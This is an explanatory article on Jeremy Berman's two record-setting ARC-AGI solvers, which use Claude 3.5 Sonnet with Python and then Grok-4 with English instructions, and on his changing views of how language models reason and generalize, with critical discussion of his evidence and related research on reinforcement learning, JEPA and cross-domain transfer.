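# Jeremy Berman on generalization, reasoning models and what ARC-AGI reveals

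## Jeremy Berman and his two programs for the ARC puzzles

Jeremy Berman is an AI researcher who twice took first place on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI, a test made of small visual puzzles that are easy for people but were long hard for AI systems. His first winning program scored 53.6% in December 2024, and his second scored 29.4% on a harder edition of the test in September 2025. He came to the field from startups, and the first program was his first piece of AI research. When ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, announced its result in *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he was co-founder and co-chief executive of Params, which let software teams book calls with expert engineers. He then went to Reflection AI to work on the later stages of training language models. After that he joined the founding team of humans&, which aims to build assistants that understand a person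 over the long term, as he told the newsletter Roko's Basilisk in *Why ARC Is Still One Of The Hardest Tests for AI*.

### The puzzles and the models

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle shows two or more example pairs, typically three, in which an unstated rule turns an input grid into an output grid. Grids can measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours. The solver then has two attempts to produce the output for a new input grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so nobody should be able to prepare for a particular one. The rules assume only what small children know about objects, shapes and counting.

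Here is a made-up puzzle, much smaller than most, with 0 for an empty cell and other digits for colours:

```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
2 0 0    2 0 0     0 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 4    ? ? ?
0 0 0 →  2 0 0     0 3 0 →  0 3 0     0 0 0 →  ? ? ?
0 0 0    2 0 0     0 0 0    0 3 0     2 0 0    ? ? ?
```

In both examples, colour runs down from a coloured cell to the bottom edge. The first example alone could also mean that a coloured cell fills its whole column, but the second rules that out because the cell above the 3 stays empty. In the test grid, the 4 therefore fills the right-hand column, and the 2 stays as it is because it is already on the bottom row.

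The first edition of the test is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025. It keeps the same format but has harder puzzles, many of which take several steps of reasoning.

Berman's programs give these puzzles to large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next piece of it. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, engineers adjust the weights until the network predicts huge amounts of existing text well. TWiT, a podcast network that had Berman on as a guest, likens the result to an advanced autocompleter. Post-training then trains the model to follow instructions. One method of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers, some answers earn a reward, and training makes the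 rewarded kind more likely. When developers apply RL to long worked answers, they get a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers.

All of that happens before anyone asks the model a question. Test-time compute is the computation used to answer the question. A user can use more of it by letting the model write for longer, or by asking for 500 answers and keeping the best. Both of Berman's programs take the second approach, and neither changes the weights of the model it uses.

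### The 2024 program: Python functions

Reasoning models had only just appeared in late 2024, and Berman used an ordinary LLM, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As he explains in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, he asked it for a Python function that turns input grids into output grids, rather than for the missing grid itself, because a program can test only the function. It runs the function on the puzzle's example inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs, which the puzzle provides. A function that reproduces all of them has probably captured the rule.

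He borrowed the idea of breeding from genetic algorithms, which keep the best candidates in a set and vary them. He named the method evolutionary test-time compute. For each puzzle, it works as follows.

1. Sonnet writes 50 functions. If none of them reproduces every example, it writes another 200. The small first batch saves money on easy puzzles.
2. The program runs every function on the example inputs. It ranks the functions by the number of example grids they get exactly right, and then by the number of correct cells in the grids they get wrong. In the made-up puzzle above, a function that paints the whole column solves one example out of two and gets eight cells out of nine in the other.
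3. The ten best functions go back to Sonnet, each in a prompt of its own, for ten revised versions apiece. Two more rounds follow, with five parents and five revisions each.
4. Alongside this, a second track runs for two rounds with prompts that contain several parent functions at once. Berman calls this pooling.
5. The program takes the two best functions from all rounds whose outputs differ, runs them on the test input and submits both grids.

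The single-parent track can produce up to 400 functions. With the pooled track, Berman puts the maximum at 500 functions from 31 different prompts. Each prompt included a worked solution, an instruction to reason step by step, and every grid in four forms: its dimensions, an image, a drawing in text characters and a Python list. Berman found that showing each grid in several forms helped, but the exact wording of the instruction to reason made hardly any difference.

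Pooling addresses a weakness of refining only the highest-scoring functions. Berman imagines a puzzle with three examples. Thirty functions solve examples 1 and 2, a single function solves example 3, and none solves all three. If the program keeps the ten best, all ten come from the thirty, and it loses the function that solved example 3, along with the only clue to the part of the rule that the others miss. Further rounds then refine ten versions of the same partly correct idea. A pooled prompt avoids this by including functions that do well on each example, so Sonnet can try to combine them. But the prompt is longer, so it costs more, and LLMs tend to use longer prompts less well. Berman's rule of thumb was that if pooling doubles the cost of a prompt and raises accuracy by only 30%, running the cheaper prompt twice may be better. He did not settle the question and ran both tracks.

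Berman says he arrived at most of this by trial and error "(and vibes)", since he had only a few thousand dollars' worth of access to Sonnet. He ran one larger experiment to test whether revising over several generations helps. It used 60 training puzzles and 200 calls to Sonnet for each puzzle. One version used all 200 calls on first attempts and solved 42 puzzles. The other made 50 calls in each of four generations and solved 45. Berman took the result as confirmation that revising over more generations works better.

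A difference of three puzzles is weak evidence that the four-generation version is better. Both versions faced the same 60 puzzles, so the comparison depends only on those that one version solved and the other missed, and Berman does not say how many there were. At best, the four-generation version solved three puzzles that the other missed and missed none that the other solved. If the two versions were equally good, three such differences would all favor the four-generation version one time in eight. If each version solved some puzzles that the other missed, the evidence is even weaker.

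He adds that 19 of the 45 solutions came from the later generations, but that figure overstates the advantage of revision. The first 50 attempts must have solved the other 26, and 200 first attempts solved 42. So 150 extra first attempts solved about 16 more puzzles and 150 revisions about 19, which is again a difference of three. The kind of failure he saw is a better argument for revision. On some of the puzzles that the one-generation version never solved, it produced many functions that were wrong in only one or two cells. A revision can fix such an error, while a new attempt discards the nearly correct function.

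ARC Prize ran the finished program on 100 unpublished puzzles. It scored 53.6%, compared with Ryan Greenblatt's previous record of 43% and 14% for Sonnet without search. The public leaderboard carried no prize money because, unlike the official competition, it allowed commercial models over the internet. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the cost of the run as $2,900, or $29 a puzzle. Eric Pang, who later built a solver on Berman's ideas, gives the same $29 in *arc_agi*. He calculated it by multiplying 500 calls by a typical price per call, and he thought it was too low. The two figures may well not be independent.

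### The 2025 program: English instructions

Ten months later, Berman built a second program that uses English instead of Python but keeps the evolutionary design. The program uses Grok-4, a reasoning model from xAI, and Berman describes it in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*.

Grok-4 first writes 30 sets of instructions for turning inputs into outputs. To score a set, other Grok-4 calls apply it to each example input as though that input were the test, and the program compares the grids they produce with the correct ones. It counts the examples solved and, where a grid is wrong, the share of correct cells. If no set is perfect, Grok-4 revises each of the best five once. The revision prompt includes the instructions, the grids they led to, the correct grids and a text diagram that marks the differences. If none is perfect yet, Grok-4 is given the five best together and writes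 five new ones to try to combine what worked. A puzzle can therefore use at most 40 candidates, less than a tenth of the old maximum. According to SourcePulse's *arc-lang-public*, a summary of the published code, the strongest instructions then produce several possible grids for the test input.

Pooling had become harder in the meantime. Reasoning models write so much before they answer that, on many puzzles, putting more than two sets of instructions in a prompt pushed the model past its length limit and stalled it. That may be why the program runs a pooled round only at the end, as a last resort.

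Berman says he left Python because the rules of ARC-AGI-2 often depend on context, and the code for them becomes "unwieldy" and "brittle". "Continue the pattern around the largest object" is one short line of English. A Python function for the same rule has to specify what counts as an object, whether cells that touch at a corner belong together, what happens when two objects tie for largest, and what a pattern is. A mistake in any of these spoils the output. A capable reader of the English line fills in these details by looking at the grid.

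But the program has then lost its independent checker. A Python interpreter runs a function exactly as written and gets the same result every time, so a low score in 2024 meant that the function was wrong. In 2025 a low score can mean either that the instructions were wrong or that Grok-4 made a mistake in following good ones. If, for illustration, it applied a correct rule without error to nine grids out of ten, that rule would get a perfect score on three examples only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The rest of the time, the program would try to repair instructions that were already correct. The model may also interpret a vague instruction in a way that produces the right grids on the examples, then interpret the same words differently on the test. Berman reports in the same essay that reasoning models, the kind of model doing the checking here, will insist an object is symmetrical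 when it plainly is not.

The loss matters less for two reasons. The answers are still known, so the model only carries out the instructions, and an ordinary comparison of cells decides whether a grid is right. Grok-4 will also have to apply the winning instructions to the test grid, so the score should arguably reflect both the instructions and Grok-4's skill in following them. The method then depends on how reliable the model is. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, says that programs in natural language were not possible with models weaker than Grok-4.

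Pang's solver is a rough check on whether Python had reached its limit, because he also used Grok-4 in the same month but had it write Python. The table's 2025 costs for ARC-AGI-1 are each builder's own figures. The costs for ARC-AGI-2 are the totals ARC Prize lists, $3,648 for Berman and $476 for Pang, divided by the 120 puzzles in the set.

| Program | Form of the rules | Test | Score | Cost per puzzle |
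|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berman, 2024 | Python | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.6% | about $29 |
| Berman, 2025 | English | ARC-AGI-1 | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| Pang, 2025 | Python | ARC-AGI-1 | 77.1% | $2.56 |
| Berman, 2025 | English | ARC-AGI-2 | 29.4% | about $30.40 |
| Pang, 2025 | Python | ARC-AGI-2 | 26.0% | about $3.97 |

On ARC-AGI-2, English beats Python by the equivalent of about four puzzles, at nearly eight times the cost. The comparison isn't clean, because Pang's solver also carried useful functions from one puzzle to the next, in a library it had filled beforehand on 1,000 training puzzles, and it made only ten calls per puzzle. Still, if Python couldn't easily express solutions to ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a Python solver with such a small budget should have fallen much further behind. Most of the jump from 53.6% to 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 probably comes from the change of model, since Pang scored nearly as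 high with Python.

The harder test also cost Berman more than three and a half times as much per puzzle. Puzzles left unsolved after the first 30 attempts explain only part of the increase, because the later rounds add at most ten candidates. The rest presumably comes from longer chains of thought.

Berman described the method in a paper, *From Parrots to Von Neumanns*, and ARC Prize (2025) gave it one of five $2,500 runner-up awards, from a field of 90 papers. ARC Prize considers the program a leading example of what it calls a refinement loop, in which a system generates many candidates, checks them to get feedback, and repeats the cycle on the same puzzle until the result fits all the examples. A survey of the field in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) calls his work a starting point for later systems that combine LLMs with evolution. Imbue (2026), an AI company, uses both of his languages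 in a recent system of this type. The model describes the rule in plain English first and then writes it as Python, so the interpreter again does the checking.

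## His view of generalization: from guessing to gaps in reasoning

Both of Berman's essays start from the observation that LLMs struggle with grid puzzles that people find easy. Both conclude that LLMs generalize badly, meaning that they do poorly on cases unlike their training data. In December 2024 his explanation was that LLMs could not reason at all and only guessed, but by September 2025 he thought they reasoned in some areas but not in others.

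### December 2024: educated guessing

Berman's earlier argument relies on the distinction between deduction and induction. In deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, then Socrates is mortal. In induction, past cases only make a conclusion likely. If everyone observed so far died before 110, Socrates probably will too. Berman wrote that people solve an ARC puzzle by guessing a pattern and then testing the guess deductively, step by step. LLMs learn by predicting the next word, which is induction. He concluded that they are incapable of deduction and that any appearance of it is an illusion.

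LLMs often get logical problems right. Berman's explanation was that words that sound right are more often true than words that sound wrong, so a good imitator of human text will produce many true statements, just as a parrot in a courthouse repeats more correct statements than a parrot in a madhouse. LLMs do better when told to work in steps because they then imitate a careful person's steps, which tend to lead to correct conclusions. His evidence was the output of his own program, in which most of Sonnet's answers contained plainly false statements that did not follow from its assumptions. He thought these errors were too systematic to compare with occasional human slips.

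He saw two ways LLMs might still lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). First, their imitation of deduction might become indistinguishable from real deduction. As a test of this, he proposed that he would call an LLM AGI if it discovered Einstein's theory of special relativity using only data from before 1905. Second, searching through many guesses might replace deduction, as it did in his program, but that requires a way to check the guesses. He doubted that search alone would be enough and thought a new architecture might be needed.

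The weak step in this argument is the inference from how a model learns to what it can do. A network trained to predict the digits that follow "4817 + 2596 =" and millions of other sums could store the answers, but a procedure for adding digits and carrying takes up much less room and also works on sums that weren't in the training data. If training finds that procedure, it does so by induction, but each use of the procedure is still as deductive as a pupil's, and pupils also learn to carry from examples. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* raises a related objection, that the parrot comparison fits the language models of around 2010, which recorded how often words followed one another, but not LLMs, which form internal representations that generalize well beyond the training data.

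Researchers at Anthropic looked for such representations directly in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. A representation of Texas became active on the way to "Austin", and when the researchers replaced it with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had merely memorized the sentence, its answer would not depend on this middle step. According to the encyclopedia article *Stochastic parrot*, the team also found signs of planning ahead, though the article describes the model's inferences as fuzzy. The work covers one model and a few prompts, which is enough to refute the claim that LLMs never chain inferences, but not to show how reliably they do it.

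ARC is also an odd test of deduction. By Berman's definitions, finding a puzzle's rule is induction, because three examples never prove a rule. Applying the rule is deduction, and in his 2024 program the Python interpreter did that. Sonnet's low score therefore reflects its induction, which he thought LLMs could do, at least as much as its deduction. The relativity bar has the same problem. Einstein assumed that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for every observer in steady motion, and the rest follows by fairly short deductions. The hard part was choosing those assumptions, which deduction does not supply. Testing a model against this bar would also require training it only on material from before 1905, since current models were trained on texts about relativity.

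### September 2025: areas where logic fails

Two weeks after Berman's first record, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 beat it with 75.7%. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 844 transcript* (2025), he calls this a "light bulb moment". Until then he had agreed with Chollet that LLMs do badly on anything outside their training distribution, the range of cases that their training data covers. By September 2025 Berman thought this was half right, because networks learn only their training distribution but reasoning can be part of it. A model that had learned to reason in general could then use that skill to solve unfamiliar puzzles. He expected models to learn it through reinforcement learning.

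He calls reasoning the skill that enables a model to acquire all its other skills. He reportedly also called it the "meta-skill" in a podcast interview that same month, but the exact wording is uncertain. The summary in Machine Learning Street Talk's *New top score on ARC-AGI-2-pub (29.4%)* (2025) attributes the words "reasoning is that meta-skill" to him. Its list of key quotations gives a longer version twice without naming the speaker, and one begins with "He says", so part of it may paraphrase someone else, perhaps Chollet. The idea is certainly Berman's, because it is in his essay, and he spoke on TWiT of "the skill that builds other skills".

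The idea conflates logical consistency with the ability to come up with rules. Berman's essay describes the missing skill as pure logical deduction and consistency, but a perfectly consistent solver could still fail an ARC puzzle by never thinking of the right rule. Two months later, he said on TWiT that the engine of generality is reasoning "with sufficient creativity", which partly addresses this problem.

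Berman thinks current models lack the general skill because they have dead reasoning zones, areas of their weights where logic does not work. People, he says, have only dead knowledge zones, things they don't know. His evidence is more than 100,000 traces, or written-out chains of thought, in which reasoning models produced obviously false instructions for ARC puzzles. His main example is the false claims about symmetry, where he says the models cannot recognize the error even when someone corrects them. On TWiT he suggested that an unfamiliar question activates weights that hold material memorized in pretraining, where the model has not learned to think for itself, so it guesses. He therefore still thinks models parrot, as he did in 2024, but now attributes this to only part of the model.

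Berman thinks the dead zones persist because of fused circuits. A circuit here is a set of connections in the network that together do one job. He thinks a person has one compact store of logic and uses it for everything, so a logical economist who learns to code becomes a logical programmer. A model trained on mathematics, however, learns logic tied to mathematical knowledge, and when it trains on code it learns logic again, tied to code. Berman accepts that some of this logic carries over, for instance from mathematics to economics, but considers the transfer incomplete.

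Berman still thought that LLMs generalize poorly and lack the general logic that people have. He no longer claimed that they cannot deduce, and he now looked mainly to training for a solution, whereas earlier he had thought of a new architecture. He was not certain that training would work. On TWiT, he said his colleagues at Reflection were divided over whether AI would become general or remain "spiky", meaning superhuman only where it has good training data.

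The 100,000 traces are weaker evidence than they seem. Berman does not say how many traces he collected in total, so the failure rate is unknown, and since his program can write 40 sets of instructions for one puzzle, the traces may cover far fewer than 100,000 puzzles. A mistake about symmetry also need not be a mistake in logic. "This object is symmetrical" is a premise, and a model that misreads a grid can reason correctly from a false premise to a wrong answer. ARC Prize (2025) commended a paper by Hu and colleagues titled *ARC-AGI is a Vision Problem!* One could separate misreading from faulty reasoning by giving the model a correct description of each grid in words and checking whether the errors remain.

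Ryan Greenblatt, whose record Berman beat in 2024, takes a more favorable view of how LLMs handle these puzzles. He argues that they do learn within a prompt, though less well than people, and he attributed part of GPT-4o's difficulty to how poorly it sees grids. The model's weights are fixed and every puzzle has a new rule, so a model that finds the rule must have got it from the examples in the prompt. Many ARC rules combine familiar operations in a new way, and working out the combination from three examples is a modest kind of learning, even if someone who held Berman's 2024 view could describe it as only matching the examples to a stored pattern.

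Greenblatt treats failure as a matter of degree, and Berman's own scores fit that view better than the idea that there are areas where a model's logic doesn't work at all. In such areas, further attempts should achieve little. Yet repeated attempts and feedback raised Sonnet's score on ARC-AGI-1 from 14% to 53.6%. On ARC-AGI-2, Berman gives 16% as the best score for an LLM alone, and his program reached 29.4% with Grok-4. A model must have usually failed many of the extra puzzles but sometimes solved them. The roughly 70% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that his program missed may still include some that no number of attempts would solve.

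### Human logic depends on the subject too

Like Berman, ARC Prize holds that AI reasoning is tied to what a model knows, while human reasoning is not bound to knowledge. Decades of psychology research count against the claim about humans.

The best-known experiment is Peter Wason's selection task from the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people miss the 7, and many choose the 4, which cannot break the rule. Yet when the same logic is presented as a rule that beer drinkers must be over 18, with cards showing beer, cola, 25 and 16, most people correctly check the beer and the 16.

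Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that people judge an argument partly by its subject and by what they already believe. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews similar findings for syllogisms and for judgments of probability. LLMs also tend to accept a syllogism with a believable conclusion whether or not the conclusion follows, as one would expect if they were repeating their training data rather than deducing. But since people do the same, if the effect shows that LLMs lack deduction, it shows that people lack it too.

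*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) tested people and models on the same three kinds of problem. Both did well on simple inferences, where content had little effect, and worse on syllogisms, where content mattered a great deal. On the Wason task, the models were generally more accurate than the people but also more affected by content. These models predated reasoning models and were the kind Berman said could only guess.

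People therefore have something like dead reasoning zones too, and an abstract rule about cards falls into one. Berman's contrast between people and models may still hold as a difference of degree, since people do well on ARC puzzles, which are also abstract. His remark about correction could also point to a real difference if people usually see their mistake once someone explains it and models don't, but he gives no figures for that.

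### Does reasoning carry over from one subject to another?

If a model's reasoning circuits are tied to particular subjects, RL on mathematics should improve its performance in mathematics a great deal and in other subjects only a little. Several studies have tested this by training a model on one subject and evaluating it on others.

RL on mathematics or code barely improves models on subjects that demand a lot of knowledge. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared existing models before and after RL on mathematics, code or both. On average they improved by 11.08% on mathematics and 5.82% on code, but slipped by 0.27% on knowledge-heavy tasks. Because these models differ in many ways besides their training subjects, the researchers also trained their own models on single subjects. Gains again passed between mathematics and code but did not reach the knowledge-heavy subjects. These results do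 not clearly support Berman, because a model can fail a medical question for lack of medical knowledge (in his terms, a dead knowledge zone), and RL on equations will not teach it medicine.

Logic puzzles are a better test because they need few facts, and the results on them mostly support his view. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), RL on mathematics made models better at unseen mathematics problems from easy to hard, but the larger models got worse at zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) covers six subjects, and logic was among those that gained little from training on the others. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a small model with four billion weights improved at logic and puzzles mainly when it trained on them.

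The exception is *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), where training on one set of mathematics data raised the average puzzle score from 9.07% to 24.08%, and training on another raised it to 21.13%. Some of that rise may come from learning to follow instructions, which helps on many kinds of test, rather than from better logic. The researchers noticed that the untrained model often ignored an instruction to use every number exactly once. The same training made the model worse at coding, whereas *Breaking Barriers* found that training on mathematics improves coding, so whether training in one domain helps or hurts another can depend on the model and the data.

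One result in *When Domains Interact* doesn't fit fused circuits so easily. Training on any of the four subjects raised the mathematics score, with puzzles helping least and mathematics most. If a model's puzzle logic were tied to puzzles, it should not help with algebra at all. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* suggests that RL on almost any subject brings out ability the model already has, because pretraining data is full of mathematics, code and science. Easy tests improve readily with training on other subjects, but harder ones need examples from their own.

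That explanation supports the link between reasoning and knowledge but does not require a separate logic for each subject. A model with one general logic, which it could apply only where it knew enough about the subject, would get much the same scores.

Even if logic is tied to a subject, that subject can be broader than a single branch of mathematics. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a small model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Its success rate in real analysis, the theory behind calculus, rose from 0.23 to 0.46, although that field made up only 6.7% of the RL data. The model also improved on four ordinary mathematics tests.

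Berman's claim about fused circuits concerns the inside of a network, which test scores reveal only indirectly. More direct evidence comes from a paper by Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2025), which proposed the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. According to the show notes on VoiceRank, the paper came up half an hour into the Machine Learning Street Talk interview. "Fractured" means that a network stores one concept in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that things that should vary independently affect one another. Berman's fused circuits would be both, with logic split into copies and each copy mixed up with its subject matter.

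Kumar and colleagues worked with small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained other networks in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures. The two kinds of network produced similar pictures but differed internally. Changing one weight in the bred network for a skull could open the skull's mouth or close an eye, while a similar change in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that had no recognizable meaning.

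This shows that a network can give correct output even when its internal representation is disorderly, and that ordinary training can produce such a network. That LLMs are like this is still a hypothesis. A network that only has to draw one skull gains nothing from a reusable idea of a mouth, but an LLM encounters addition in thousands of settings and benefits from reusing what it learns. Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that components that help with plain sums were also active when the model worked out dates in journal citations, so at least some of what LLMs learn is not tied to one subject.

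### New knowledge and the proofs of 2026

The interview also covered whether AI can create knowledge or only recombine what people have written. The VoiceRank notes include an "invention circuit" that would provide real creative synthesis, but only as a theme of the conversation, so the strong claim that LLMs only recombine cannot safely be attributed to Berman. In November 2025 he was more optimistic about RL. His example on TWiT was move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against a human champion. People thought the move was crazy at the time, but it turned out to be brilliant.

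Open problems in mathematics have since provided a stricter test. Their answers cannot be in the training data, which is the safeguard Berman wanted from the 1905 cutoff. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which set a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) describes a second case. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language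 in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Whether this is recombination depends on how broadly the word is used. Every proof combines accepted steps, so in the broadest sense all of mathematics is recombination, including Einstein's deductions. If the word means rearranging arguments to reach a result close to something already known, these cases contradict the claim. Mathematicians had the same published material for decades and found neither proof. The unit distance result is clearer evidence about AI working alone, because Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

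The proofs also rule out the unqualified 2024 claim, since LLMs have now produced long chains of valid deduction that nobody had written before. The Riemann proof is less informative about how reliably a model deduces without help, because Lean rejects a bad step at once. The model can then try again, so errors don't accumulate as they would in an unchecked argument. This is close to the second route Berman described in 2024, in which search and checking take the place of deduction.

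Neither result contradicts Berman's claims about dead reasoning zones and fused circuits. Developers train reasoning models more heavily on mathematics than on most other subjects, so a model whose logic worked only in mathematics could still have found both proofs.

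## The training changes he calls for

In 2024, Berman wanted a new architecture because of what he calls the verifier problem, the difficulty of telling good guesses from bad ones. By September 2025 he had turned to RL, and in early 2026 he turned to a method in which a model acts as its own teacher.

### The verifier problem

An ARC puzzle comes with solved examples to check a guess against, but a legal argument or a business plan does not. Berman considered training a second model to judge whether conclusions follow from their assumptions. But he thought LLMs can only make educated guesses, so the judge would have the same weakness as the model it judged, and he concluded that a verifier for AGI may itself need to be AGI.

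This leaves out how useful an imperfect judge can be. Suppose one candidate answer in 100 is right, and a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. About 16% of the accepted answers are then right, up from 1%. Generating more candidates does not raise that share, because right and wrong answers accumulate in the same proportion. A second judge would raise it to about 78% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's, but would add nothing if it made the same mistakes. The argument depends on how far models share their errors. Berman thought LLM errors were systematic, which would make extra judges much less useful.

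### Predicting concepts instead of words

The new architecture he had in mind would learn concepts directly. He wrote that people think of a cat, a mat and how the two are arranged before they choose the words "The cat sat on the mat". LLM training scores a model on the exact words, so whatever the model learns about concepts is a by-product.

He borrowed the alternative from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, whose joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from images by predicting features, lists of numbers that describe what a part of the image contains, instead of the pixels themselves. Berman's version for text would work like this:

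1. An existing LLM picks out the parts of a training text that express a concept, and the program hides one of them.
2. A network called the context encoder turns the surrounding text into features.
3. A predictor uses those features to predict the features of the hidden passage.
4. A target encoder reads the hidden passage and produces its actual features.
5. Training adjusts the weights to bring the predicted features closer to the actual ones.

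Ordinary training on the sentence "The bridge was closed, so the ambulance took a longer route" favors the exact words "took a longer route" over "made a detour". In Berman's scheme, the two phrases should have nearly the same features, so a prediction that fits one would also score well against the other. However, the encoders could make prediction trivial by giving every passage identical features. LeCun's image models guard against this by updating the target encoder only slowly, as a running average of the context encoder.

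Later that month, Berman announced that he was working on such a model, LANG-JEPA, in a post reproduced on SuperX, a site that profiles social media accounts. His September 2025 essay does not mention it. Other researchers have since combined JEPA with language models in less radical ways. JEPA Wiki's *LLM-JEPA* describes a method that keeps the usual training on words and adds a second objective, such as predicting the features of a code change from those of the written request for it. *JEPA-Reasoner* (2025) is closer to Berman's idea because one component reasons entirely in features and another produces the words.

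Berman hoped that predicting concepts would teach a model the necessary relationships between them, which deduction requires. But he called word prediction induction and said it could never amount to deduction. The same objection applies to a model that learns which concepts tend to appear together, because it is still learning from past cases.

### Does RL solve the verifier problem?

By September 2025, Berman thought RL over chains of thought had been the obvious next step. He wrote that a model trained only on text learns what sounds correct, whereas with RL it learns "what words to output to be correct". He had chosen Grok-4 for his second program because it stayed logically consistent over long stretches of thinking, which he credited to its RL training.

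Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used form of RL. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores each one. If two answers out of eight are right, training makes every token (a word or part of a word) in those two more likely and every token in the other six less likely. Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing a plausible mistake that appears in the text, whereas GRPO penalizes the same mistake when it leads to a wrong answer.

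But RL still needs a verifier to decide which answers are right, though during training rather than when the model is used. This helps because developers can train the model on questions with known answers, and it can then work on questions whose answers aren't known. How much RL helps with those questions depends on whether reasoning carries over between subjects, and the evidence on that is mixed.

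The reward is also a loose measure of logic, because a chain of thought with two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one. For work without an answer key, developers can use ratings from people or from another model, but training then favors whatever convinces the rater, which brings back much of the problem of answers that merely sound correct. RL should therefore help most in subjects such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and least in open-ended work.

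### Knowledge as a web or a tree

In his interview with Machine Learning Street Talk on 27 September 2025, Berman went further and questioned how models acquire knowledge. According to two summaries of the interview, VoiceRank and Few Tokens' *Knowledge representation*, he contrasted webs, where facts are linked because they occur together, with trees, where each fact follows from more basic ones.

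Someone with a web of knowledge about water might know that ice floats and that pipes burst in a frost, but as two separate facts. Someone with a tree derives both from the fact that water expands when it freezes. The second person can work out that if a liquid shrinks when it freezes, its solid form sinks and the pipes survive, while the first has no basis for predicting either.

According to VoiceRank, Berman thinks pretraining produces a web when AI needs causal structure. Machine Learning Street Talk's list includes a stronger quotation, that trees can only grow "from the ground up", in new training environments that replace pretraining. The list does not name the speaker, so Berman may not have said it. In his essay from the same month, he is more moderate and describes RL as a way to make pretrained weights logically consistent.

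The picture fits mathematics and physics better than it fits most other knowledge. Nobody can deduce that Austin is the capital of Texas, so even an ideal reasoner has to memorize many facts.

In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025), Seungwook Han, Jyothish Pari and colleagues do argue for replacing pretraining. They agree with Berman that LLMs mix reasoning with knowledge. Their reason is that most text records results without the reasoning behind them. A model that sees "3 × 4 = 12" can memorize the answer, while one that sees "3 × 4 = 4 + 4 + 4 = 12" has a better chance of learning to multiply.

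They propose using reinforcement learning from the start of training. A model that picks at random from about 40,000 tokens would almost never produce anything worth rewarding, so it would first practice on artificial tasks with a tiny vocabulary and move to natural language later. It would keep its facts in an external memory and reason over only a small amount of text at a time, to give it fewer chances to exploit accidental patterns.

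They cite the board game Go as a precedent. AlphaGo trained on human games before RL, and AlphaZero, which used RL alone, surpassed it. Han and colleagues repeated the comparison on a small 9×9 board and report that starting from expert games limited what RL could find later. But Go has rules that determine who won, whereas a model that learns language through rewards alone would face the verifier problem from the start of training.

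They also tested whether the LLMs of the time could use familiar algorithms in two unfamiliar programming languages. One has only eight commands, and in the other, Befunge, programs can run in any direction across a grid. The prompts explained the full rules and gave examples. In the eight-command language, GPT-4o printed two-letter words correctly at most 13% of the time, compared with 64% to 71% for o1, an early reasoning model. GPT-4o scored 0% at copying a five-character string and o1 scored 95%, but o1 sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time. In Befunge, GPT-4o printed words perfectly when given ten examples and o1 reached 93%, but both scored zero at computing factorials and Fibonacci numbers.

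These results describe models from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. Even then, they supported Berman's essay at least as well as they supported RL from scratch, because o1 got its RL after ordinary pretraining. o1 also had an advantage in only one of the two languages. The eight-command language tests careful counting as well as reasoning, since printing a K requires raising a memory cell to exactly 75.

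### Learning without forgetting

However a model was first trained, training it on something new can damage skills it already has. The same weights support many skills, so a change that improves the model's chemistry may make its coding worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it makes it hard to build a model that keeps learning after its release.

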